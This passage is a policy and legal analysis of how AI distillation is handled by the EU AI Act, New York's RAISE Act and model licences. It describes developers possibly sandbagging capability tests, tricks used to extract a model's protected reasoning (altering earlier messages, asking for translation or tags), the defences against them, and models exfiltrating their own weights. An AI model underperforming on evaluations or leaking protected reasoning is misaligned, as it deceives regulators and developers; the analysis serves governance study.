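A more general problem is that the Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects the level to change as models improve. Imitators tend to arrive after their teachers, so a student that reaches the level its teacher had a year earlier may no longer match the most advanced models, although it can do everything that made the teacher worrying at the time. The Act's test is relative to the frontier, while the argument for judging models by capability is about what they can do in absolute terms, so the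 two tests can give different results for the same imitator.

### How the Commission counts training compute

If nobody has shown that a student model has high-impact capabilities, its maker's duties depend in practice on the compute count. Under the general rule in an annex to the guidelines, providers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. The Commission gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

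| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the maker discards | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the maker merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not |
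| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | Need not |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | Need not |

The second row covers output distillation. The teacher makes one "forward pass", a single run of the text so far through its weights, for each token it generates. If the teacher's answers are not public, these forward passes count towards the student's compute total. In the Commission's example, a maker generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the maker needed them all to find the 10.

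The annex does not specify whether it matters whose machines run the computation. When a maker distils a rival's model, the rival's servers run the forward passes. The better reading is that these passes count toward the compute threshold, because the text contains no exception for them and they contributed to the student's capabilities just as much as if the maker had run them itself.

The result is different if the outputs are public. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from everything else online. Under that wording, a developer could collect a rival's outputs, post them on a public website and then train on them without counting the compute the rival's model used to generate them.

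The count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is narrower and includes only compute that directly updates the model's own weights, so the teacher's forward passes don't affect whether a student is a general-purpose model.

Paragraph 122 of the guidelines lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that providers need not include, whether or not the parent is a separate model. The law firm DLA Piper is therefore wrong about distillation when it writes, in its summary of the guidelines, that the compute used to create the original must be counted for distilled or quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

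The firm's account is stronger for quantised versions, since these start from existing weights and the annex counts the compute used to produce those weights, at least for the 10^25 test. The account may also reflect the Commission's lifecycle rule, which gives a developer's own distilled version the large model's status without adding up compute, but does not cover a rival's student model.

Erben and colleagues had proposed leaving out even more. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their examples of computation that counts include a teacher supplying its probabilities for all possible tokens during the student's training. Stored answers collected through an API seem to fall outside that rule, because any other maker could reuse them.

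### The example student and the 10^25 threshold

The student with 70 billion parameters used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training. Suppose its data included 16 million exchanges, the total in Anthropic's first report, at 2,000 tokens each, and that the teacher has 400 billion active parameters. (Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, and engineers call that part active.) A forward pass takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. The teacher's share is therefore

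C_generation ≈ 2 × P_teacher × tokens = 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This adds 0.4 per cent to the student's total, which stays well below 10^25. If the teacher's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP also counted, the student's total would be about fifty times the threshold.

Counting discarded answers adds little compute. If the maker kept only one exchange in ten, the teacher generated 160 million to yield the 16 million, and the teacher's share rises to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent. For the total to reach 10^25 FLOP, the maker would have to obtain about 2.3 billion exchanges, roughly twelve times the number in Anthropic's September report for all companies combined.

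The maker has to guess the teacher's size, since developers of closed models rarely publish it. The guess hardly matters here, because even if the teacher were ten times as large as assumed, the error would be less than 4 per cent of the total, and the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. The guess could change the outcome only for a student whose own training compute was already close to the threshold.

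Existing weights add far more to the compute count. Erben and colleagues put the pre-training of Llama 3 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that built on those weights, and changed the model enough to become a provider, would start well above the threshold. If it instead trained a fresh model on Llama's answers, it would add only the compute used to generate them, though the two models might be equally capable.

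The Commission does not explain why it leaves out the parent's training, but there are practical reasons to do so. Outsiders seldom know how much compute went into a closed model, and a maker who used a few thousand answers from a frontier model would otherwise have to count that model's entire training run, even if the resulting model was weak. However, leaving it out means the threshold barely captures output distillation, because learning from even the most expensive model in the world adds only slightly to the total a maker reports.

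### Whether regulators can rely on capability tests

A strong argument for compute thresholds is that they can give early warning. Erben and colleagues think a developer will usually know that a model is going to pass the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A capability test needs a finished model, and according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. If a student model is open-weight, users may have thousands of copies by the time the Commission has tested and designated it. But the threshold gives no early warning of a student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so for most imitators a late capability test is the only one available.

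Compute is also easier to verify, in principle. A regulator can compare an estimate based on the maker's hardware with one based on the model's size and data, or ask cloud companies for their records. Erben and colleagues concede that regulators would often need help from other governments, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. If an imitator's maker is in a third country, it might not cooperate. But if the weights are public, the AI Office can download the model and test it without anyone's help.

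Agreeing on what to test is harder. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) show how a regulator could combine several benchmarks into one number. They took the results of more than 30 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard expert questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of those results that best captures the differences between the models.

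They score a model by multiplying each benchmark result, as a fraction of 1, by its weight, adding up the products and subtracting 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

A student that got 75, 55, 70 and 90 per cent on the four tests would score about 1.9. The regulator compares this with the score of a reference model that it considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an illustrative reference. It scored 0.99, so by that comparison the student would have high-impact capabilities.

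The result depends heavily on the reference model, which the method leaves to the regulator to choose. If GPT-4o were still the reference in late 2026, many small student models would probably count as systemic-risk models, but few would if the reference were one of this year's leading models. A student model's developer could reasonably dispute either choice. The method also measures general ability, which is only loosely related to whether a model will help someone attack a power grid.

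Benchmarks also become outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might have stopped separating the best models by May 2025, and they recommended revising the tests and the reference every six months. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a capability test should be optional for providers because benchmarks change and standard methods are lacking. An optional test would do little to catch imitators, because their makers would have no reason to choose it if their compute was low.

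The complaint that tests are slow and expensive is weaker, at least for tests of this kind. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They also suggest testing in stages. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and only models that pass a second round go on to the more expensive tests, which involve multi-step programming and engineering tasks.

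A developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties could deliberately lower its model's scores, either by training the model to fail the tests or by running them carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would put off customers, because developers advertise with the same benchmarks. They would also forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would use the regulator's results if the regulator got higher scores with the developer's stated method. These answers work best for a developer that wants a reputation for strong models, and less well for one that hides a single dangerous skill and advertises the rest.

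Staffing may be the most immediate limit. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can't test every student model on the market. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) predicted that limited staffing would make the 10^25 figure matter more than a presumption should, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. He expected trouble if developers found other routes to high capability, of which distillation is one, and many more companies reached the frontier.

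Combining the two approaches would need fewer people. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping compute as the first filter and investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their makers report. An effective imitator should stand out this way, like a student trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that scored about as well as a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26. Better data or a better design could also explain the gap, so it would not prove distillation, but someone who thinks capability should decide doesn't need that proof.

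### How far the Commission has used its powers

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A higher threshold would make the workload more manageable, but larger imitators would also fall below it, and the Commission would have to rely more on designation.

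Neither change seemed close in the first half of 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold and shows no amendment. No later delegated act had come to light by early December, though a recent one can't be ruled out.

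No official designation of a model below the threshold has come to light either. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to protection for confidential business information, but no such list has turned up. The Commission can legally designate a capable imitator, but no known case shows how much evidence it would want before doing so.

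## The view that an imitator should inherit the legal status of its teacher

Under status by lineage, a model trained on a regulated model's outputs is regulated too, because of where its abilities came from. The student's maker has the duties, as on the new-model view, but they are the duties for the teacher's class of model. Some lawmakers have tried this rule, which needs less testing than a capability standard and doesn't depend on the student's own training compute.

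The main argument for this view is that a compute threshold assumes dangerous abilities are expensive to build, but output distillation makes them cheaper for everyone after the first developer. The 70-billion-parameter student in the earlier example used about one eightieth of its teacher's compute. A rule that counts only compute would regulate the company that paid for the original research but might not reach the company that copied the result. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) cites the possibility that distilled models inherit a frontier system's capabilities as one reason for Congress to act.

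One way to close the gap is to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends this for teacher models used in distillation and cites the European Commission's draft guidelines in support, but the Commission's final guidelines let providers leave out the teacher's training. The other way is to define regulated models partly by which models they were trained from, as New York did in 2025.

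Neither way requires showing that the copying was wrongful, so a supporter of lineage can agree with LawAI, a legal research institute, that "theft" is an inaccurate description of distillation.

### New York's definition, condition by condition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The signed text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

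The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model" to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Training could therefore count as distillation even if the student's developer didn't have the teacher's weights. But each of the other conditions would have excluded some imitators.

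The teacher had to meet the first definition, on both compute and cost. Few models did in June 2025. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, named Grok 3 as the only current model likely to have passed 10^26 operations. The number of qualifying teachers would have grown quickly under a projection cited in Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, which puts about 30 models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

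The same condition limited inheritance to one generation. A small model distilled from a frontier model could be a frontier model under the second definition, but a student of that small model could not, because its teacher didn't meet the first. A company could therefore have avoided frontier status for its commercial product by training an intermediate model on a frontier model's answers and then training the product on the intermediate model's answers. An imitator of a developer's own small distilled model would also have avoided that status if the distilled model had itself used less than 10^26 operations.

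The definition covered a student only if it was smaller than its teacher, but the Act didn't specify whether "smaller" meant fewer parameters, fewer active parameters or less training compute. A maker with plenty of hardware could have built a student as large as its teacher and fallen outside the definition, even though a larger student is more likely to reproduce what the teacher can do. New York's attorney general would also have had to establish the size of a closed teacher.

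The requirement that a student's capabilities be "similar or equivalent" to its teacher's excluded weak students, presumably on purpose. But the maker of a specialised student, one that matched its teacher at breaking into computer networks and was poor at everything else, could argue that the two models' capabilities as a whole were not similar.

Training a student to predict the teacher's stored answers token by token is supervised learning. Training by reward usually isn't, so a student trained only on a teacher's grades, like those DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude, would probably have been outside the Act's definition, even though the grades guided all of its training. Most developers combine the two methods, and the Act set no minimum share for the supervised part.

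The Act counted only the cost of compute for "the final training run", at average published American cloud prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, the example student's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost $13 million, well over the floor. But if its maker had started from someone else's open weights and trained only on 150 million of the teacher's answers, the final run would have cost about $270,000. The Act would therefore have exempted the cheapest kind of imitator, for which the argument from cost is strongest.

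Some summaries treat the $5 million as the cost of the distillation step alone. *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes a developer who applies distillation "and spends at least $5 million to do so". The statute referred to the compute cost of the resulting model, which for a student trained from scratch in a single run is the cost of the whole run. On MultiState's reading, the example student might have escaped coverage too, because the teacher's answers accounted for only a small part of its training.

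### Who would have had the duties

The Act placed duties only on the "large developer" of a frontier model, meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute to train them. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

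The person who trained the imitator is its maker, so the teacher's developer did not acquire these duties for it. Responsibility passed from one company to another only if the first transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model. The teacher's developer did have a related duty, but only to test its own model and describe the tests in its protocol. The tests had to assess whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That seems to have included the risk of imitation, since some distilled models were frontier models.

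The $100 million test would have excluded most pure imitators. A company would have had to train eight students like the one in the example, at $13 million each, before it became a large developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer. This could give the impression that such spending was enough, but under the statute it only made the model a frontier model.

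This also weakens the best-known account of the clause. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that the clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the rental cost of training the model at about $5.6 million, just above the floor. To become a large developer, DeepSeek would have needed about 18 such models, or other frontier models costing about $94 million in total. If Mowshowitz was right about how few models had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, V3's alleged teachers probably didn't qualify either.

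The developers most clearly affected were those distilling their own models. OpenAI and Google were likely to meet the $100 million threshold because of their largest models, and MultiState gives o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of small distilled models. A small model that cost over $5 million and came close to its teacher's abilities would have needed its own safety protocol, or at least coverage under the developer's existing one. This resembles the European Commission's lifecycle rule in effect.

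The first version of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, counted any distilled student of a qualifying teacher as a frontier model, however little it cost. The $5 million figure was instead part of the large-developer test, which required at least one of the company's frontier models to have cost at least that much. The legislature moved the figure to the definition of a frontier model in the last revision, which Plural Policy (2025) dates to 9 June.

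A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post thought the floor was important for a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and then let an intern distil a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The first version would probably not have covered that fund anyway, because spending on specialised models below the frontier threshold didn't count towards the $100 million. The change helped large developers more, because they no longer had to treat every cheap distilled version as a frontier model.

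Under the signed Act, an imitator inherited only its teacher's legal category. If a court had barred the teacher's developer from deploying the teacher, the student would have stayed available until the attorney general brought a separate case against the student's maker and showed that the student also created an unreasonable risk.

### The amendment of March 2026

Hochul had signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In New York, a governor can agree changes with legislative leaders, sign the original bill and leave them to pass the changes in a second bill. The second bill, S8828, became law on 27 March 2026. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53, which was approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

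The amended RAISE Act has no distillation clause. The New York State Senate's printed text defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes this definition as almost word for word California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states now have the same compute and revenue thresholds.

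The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which was 19 March if counted from the governor's signature. The amendment came eight days later, so the distillation clause may have been in force for about a week, though nobody is known to have applied it. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

There is no known official explanation for dropping the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the signing memorandum, in which the governor objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That could refer to the distillation clause or to half a dozen others. The memorandum also addressed incident reports on models that an unaffiliated third party had modified, but an imitator's maker does not modify the teacher's model. The Senate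 passed the amendment 58 to 1 without debate, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026).

Lapowsky's reporting suggests that the distillation clause was dropped because California's law didn't have one. Two anonymous sources who had seen the governor's proposal told Lapowsky in December 2025 that it replaced the bill's entire text with California's wording, which would have removed the clause whether or not anyone objected to it specifically. One of the sources complained that the state had "let China off the hook". The governor's spokesperson declined to discuss the details.

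Under the new definition, the example student's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is only about 6 per cent of the threshold, and adding the computation the teacher used to write the answers barely changes that. The law could cover the student's maker only if the teacher's own 5 × 10^26 FLOP also counted. To count it, a court would have to treat the teacher as the "preceding foundation model" and the student as a modification of it, but distillation does not modify the teacher.

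The rules treat models built from another model's weights differently. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the original run seems to count towards the new version's total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, made this connection explicit. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both states have considered or adopted some way of linking models through their weights, but only New York's original text linked them through outputs.

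The amendment also reduced what an imitator could inherit by removing the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction under the Act. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Even if the legislature restored the distillation clause, the Act would give New York no specific power to stop an imitator from operating.

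It could be restored. The office that supervises the Act must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes, and California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year. Congress may act first. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would displace both states' laws.

### Licences that follow a model's outputs

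Private developers wrote lineage rules before legislators did. Several licences for open-weight models have clauses on new models trained with their outputs.

| Licence | Status of a model trained on outputs | What its maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M, from 2022 | A derivative, if the aim was to make it perform similarly | Pass on the licence's list of forbidden uses |
| Google's Gemma terms, from 2024 | A derivative, on the same test of purpose | Pass on the forbidden uses, and delete the model if Google ends the licence for breach |
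| Meta's Llama licences, 3.1 to 4 | No special status | Begin the model's name with "Llama" if distributing it |

The OpenRAIL licences ("open and responsible AI licences") began with research models such as BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their definition of a derivative covers any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights, parameters, activations or output, and it expressly mentions training on synthetic data. Google's Gemma terms used nearly the same wording, but also made clear that an output is not itself a derivative. A user could therefore publish Gemma's answers freely, and the derivative terms applied only if the user trained a model on those answers to imitate Gemma.

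These definitions are broader than New York's because they have no cost floor and don't require the student to be smaller than its teacher or to learn by a particular method. But they include a purpose test, which New York's lacked. The maker must have transferred the patterns to make the new model perform like the old one, which excludes a company that picked up a few of Gemma's answers while collecting text from the web.

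Of these texts, the termination clause in the Gemma terms comes closest to a recall that extends to imitators. If a licensee broke the terms and Google ended its licence, the licensee had to delete its copies of Gemma and of all derivatives, including models trained only on Gemma's outputs. But this power depended on the licensee's breach, so Google could not have used it to make a compliant company delete its student model because Gemma had turned out to be dangerous.

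Meta has loosened its terms. Its Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned the use of outputs to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed this use but required anyone distributing the resulting model to give it a name beginning with "Llama". The Llama 4 licence keeps that rule. The name is an easy, public way to record lineage, but it doesn't show a regulator how much of the student came from Llama. Google went further and released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rule on outputs. The terms for earlier Gemma versions keep the broader definition.

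None of these clauses binds a maker that bought transcripts from a data vendor and never accepted the licence. The developer could sue the vendor if the vendor had agreed to the terms, but a legislature can impose duties on the maker directly.

### Whether lineage is too broad a test

Much of the opposition to the RAISE Act concerned its breadth. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, told the legislature that duties on those who "build AI derived from frontier models" would help to deprive start-ups of the open models they depend on. The American Innovators Network, an industry campaign group, objected to the $5 million clause. Its *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argued that the clause reached much further than the headline figure of $100 million suggested, and that every start-up would eventually reach that total because it included all of a company's research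 over its lifetime.

The final text answers most of this. Only final training runs of frontier models counted towards the $100 million, so research and failed experiments did not. The campaign was right that the total had no time limit. Mowshowitz, with the help of OpenAI's o3-pro model, expected that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be making distilled models above the $5 million floor. Some of those distillers would still have been under $100 million. New York's version of the clause was more likely to miss imitators than to burden start-ups.

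One objection to a lineage rule with lower thresholds is that it would burden small research groups. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that outside researchers, including academics, commonly use distillation on the major AI companies' models. If every student model inherited its teacher's status, a university group that trained a small model on a few thousand answers would need a frontier developer's safety protocol. New York exempted academic research by accredited universities but not independent researchers, who had to rely on the cost thresholds.

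People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and in articles, often without saying so. A company that trains on recent web text will absorb output from several frontier models whether it wants to or not. New York's definition did not require intent or knowledge, and it set no minimum quantity of output. Read literally, it could have covered a smaller model that learned from such text and ended up with similar abilities, even if its maker had never sent a request to another company's model.

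Supporters can reply by borrowing the purpose test from the licences, or by limiting the rule to outputs that a maker collected systematically. Either change would protect accidental imitators but also give deliberate ones a defence. A maker that bought a large dataset could say it didn't know, or didn't ask, which models had produced it. A duty to make reasonable inquiries about purchased data would narrow that defence, but it would create more paperwork for everyone who buys training data.

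For a chain of teachers, the choice is between two bad rules. If status passes down without limit, a model can inherit duties from a distant ancestor that has almost no influence on it, and after several generations a large share of all models would legally be frontier models. If status passes down only one generation, as in New York, adding an intermediate model is enough to avoid it. A model with several teachers is easier to deal with. New York required only one qualifying teacher, so an imitator of four frontier models would have been covered if the other conditions held for any one of them.

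Supporters of inheritance usually limit it to students whose abilities remain close to those of the regulated ancestor. This gives sensible results in long chains of imitation, because only the weak descendants lose the status. But it also requires regulators to test capability, which lineage was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who thinks capability should decide legal status will ask why an equally capable model developed independently should be exempt once a regulator has measured the student's abilities.

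The view is easier to defend if lineage creates only a rebuttable presumption. A maker that knowingly trained on a frontier model's outputs at scale would be treated from the start as having a frontier model, but could rebut this by showing that its own model was much weaker. The AI Act already treats training compute above 10^25 FLOP this way. The maker would be responsible for testing its model before release. Models developed independently would still be subject to the ordinary tests.

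Such a presumption depends on developers being truthful about their training data, or on someone else being able to prove where it came from. It also penalises developers who disclose their sources. DeepSeek disclosed that its small Qwen and Llama models were trained on R1's outputs, which could be enough to trigger the presumption if R1 were a regulated teacher. A competitor that trained on the same outputs and kept no records would be treated as the maker of an ordinary small model until a regulator found out.

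## The view that the frontier developer's duties, including shutdown, should extend to imitators

One can argue that a frontier developer's duties should extend to models that other people build from its model's answers. Under a lineage rule, the student's maker has the duties, but that maker may be abroad, may hide where the student's abilities came from and may ignore regulators. The teacher's developer is easier to reach, and it chose to sell access to a powerful model, earned money from the answers and holds the account records. No law in force extends its duties this way, but several contain parts of the idea.

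The view can mean that a developer must prevent others from using its model's outputs to copy it, that it must report the copying it detects, or that it must stop the copies once they exist. These duties should be treated separately because a developer has some control over who collects its model's outputs but almost none over a finished model on someone else's machines. EU medicines law offers a precedent for separating them, since a manufacturer that suspects someone of falsifying its medicine must inform the authorities at once, regardless of who removes the fakes from sale. The comparison is imperfect because a falsified medicine carries the original manufacturer's name, while an imitator model usually carries the name of the company that made it.

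### Preventing copying under Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act lists the extra duties of providers of systemic-risk models. Two of these duties might cover distillation, though the article does not mention it.

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 connects this duty with unauthorised access, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures, and lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as examples of what to secure. The examples do not include outputs, which a developer deliberately sends to users. A rival that opens accounts under false names has unauthorised access in one sense, but the service it uses is sold to the public.

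Article 55(1)(b) fits better because it requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Training a student on a model's answers is a use of the model. If the student acquires a dangerous ability without the teacher's safeguards, part of the resulting risk stems from that use.

A leading developer would find it hard to leave distillation out of its risk assessment after telling the public how dangerous it is, though it could object that the Act means only risks from its own model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have used distillation to build models near the frontier and released them without proportionate safeguards, and that such models could cause significant harm in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November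 2026) also presents distillation as a safety issue.

A duty to mitigate a risk does not require eliminating it. Any answer can become training data, so a developer could rule out copying only by selling no access. Developers of open-weight models could not even limit copying, because anyone can run the weights privately and generate as many answers as they like. A strict duty to prevent output distillation would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of systemic-risk models, even though the Act allows their publication. If Article 55 covers distillation, it must require reasonable measures suited to how the provider releases its model.

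### What the October 2026 defences achieved

Anthropic's results give some idea of what reasonable measures can do. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. This figure counts only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before.

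Anthropic concentrates on this written-out reasoning because it is valuable for training. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许超, the company compared students trained on the full reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the students trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

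许超 describes several layers of defence. One stops customers from rewriting the conversation around a block of protected reasoning, because an attacker could change the earlier messages to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic applied this restriction to API accounts opened after 31 August 2026. A two-stage classifier checks requests for other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between certain tags. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting.

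The 90 to 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own count of an activity that distillers try to hide. It can include only the distillers Anthropic has recognised, so an attacker who evaded detection would lower the count as much as one who gave up. Like Anthropic's exchange counts, it also misses purchased transcripts and anything a maker collected before the defences existed.

A 99 per cent cut in extracted reasoning also does not mean that a student learns 99 per cent less. Final answers and summaries remain available, and students trained on summaries still scored 71.8 per cent. Their scores before training determine how much of their improvement the defence removed. If Anthropic's percentages applied to exchanges, a 90 per cent cut in the roughly 190 million exchanges it reported in September would leave about 19 million, more than the 16 million that alarmed it in February.

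OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, from an internal test in which attackers tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. Their success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The attackers were six AI models, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI knows about every attempt in such a test, so no attacker goes undetected, but the test cannot show how well the defence holds against people who are free to invent new methods.

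Even with these limits, the results weaken the claim that developers can do nothing about distillation. A regulator could now ask other providers why they have not taken similar measures.

They also suggest a reason to make prevention a legal duty. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. 许超 reports that the company admits doing nothing is easier, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. It adds that attackers can move to a less protected model. A common duty would stop careless developers from profiting at the expense of careful ones, at least where the law applies to all of them.

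### Whether a distillation campaign is a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the European Commission explained in its guidelines what the term means for models. The term covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model parameters, whether by outsiders stealing them or by a model copying its own parameters out.

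It also includes any incident or malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to a harm in the Act's definition: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Output distillation does not take the model's parameters, so the main question is whether it counts as a cyberattack or another serious breach, which depends on the method. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated the model's interactions to obtain reasoning that OpenAI had meant to protect, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. They defeated a technical safeguard, which resembles a breach, but they did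 it by sending requests to a public service.

Other campaigns are further from the ordinary meaning of a cyberattack. A company that opens false accounts and asks normal programming questions deceives the developer about who it is and breaks the terms of service, but the service works as designed. A company that buys transcripts does not access the developer's systems at all.

A purposive reading supports reporting more strongly. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches because they may affect the provider's duties to mitigate systemic risk and to protect the model. A large campaign can affect risk mitigation even without a break-in, because it may put the model's abilities beyond the provider's safeguards. The list of examples begins with "including", so it is not exhaustive. Still, a provider that had reported nothing could point to the words "cybersecurity breaches" and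 argue that a fine would penalise it for failing to guess a wider meaning.

If someone used an imitator to disrupt a power grid, the harm would be on the Act's list. But the incident would involve the imitator, whose own provider would have to report it if the imitator were a systemic-risk model. The words "directly or indirectly" might also extend the duty to the developer of the teacher model, although they describe how an incident leads to harm and don't attribute one model's incident to another model.

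American reporting rules differ in how much they depend on model weights. The New York State Senate's original RAISE Act came closest to covering distillation, because its list of safety incidents included unauthorised use of a frontier model.

| Law | Closest reportable event | Would a distillation campaign fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | Arguably, if the campaign defeats a technical safeguard |
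| New York's original RAISE Act, since replaced | Unauthorised use that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably, if the maker used fraudulent accounts to copy a dangerous ability |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Unauthorised use to cause or materially enable critical harm | Only if the campaign was itself a step towards such harm |
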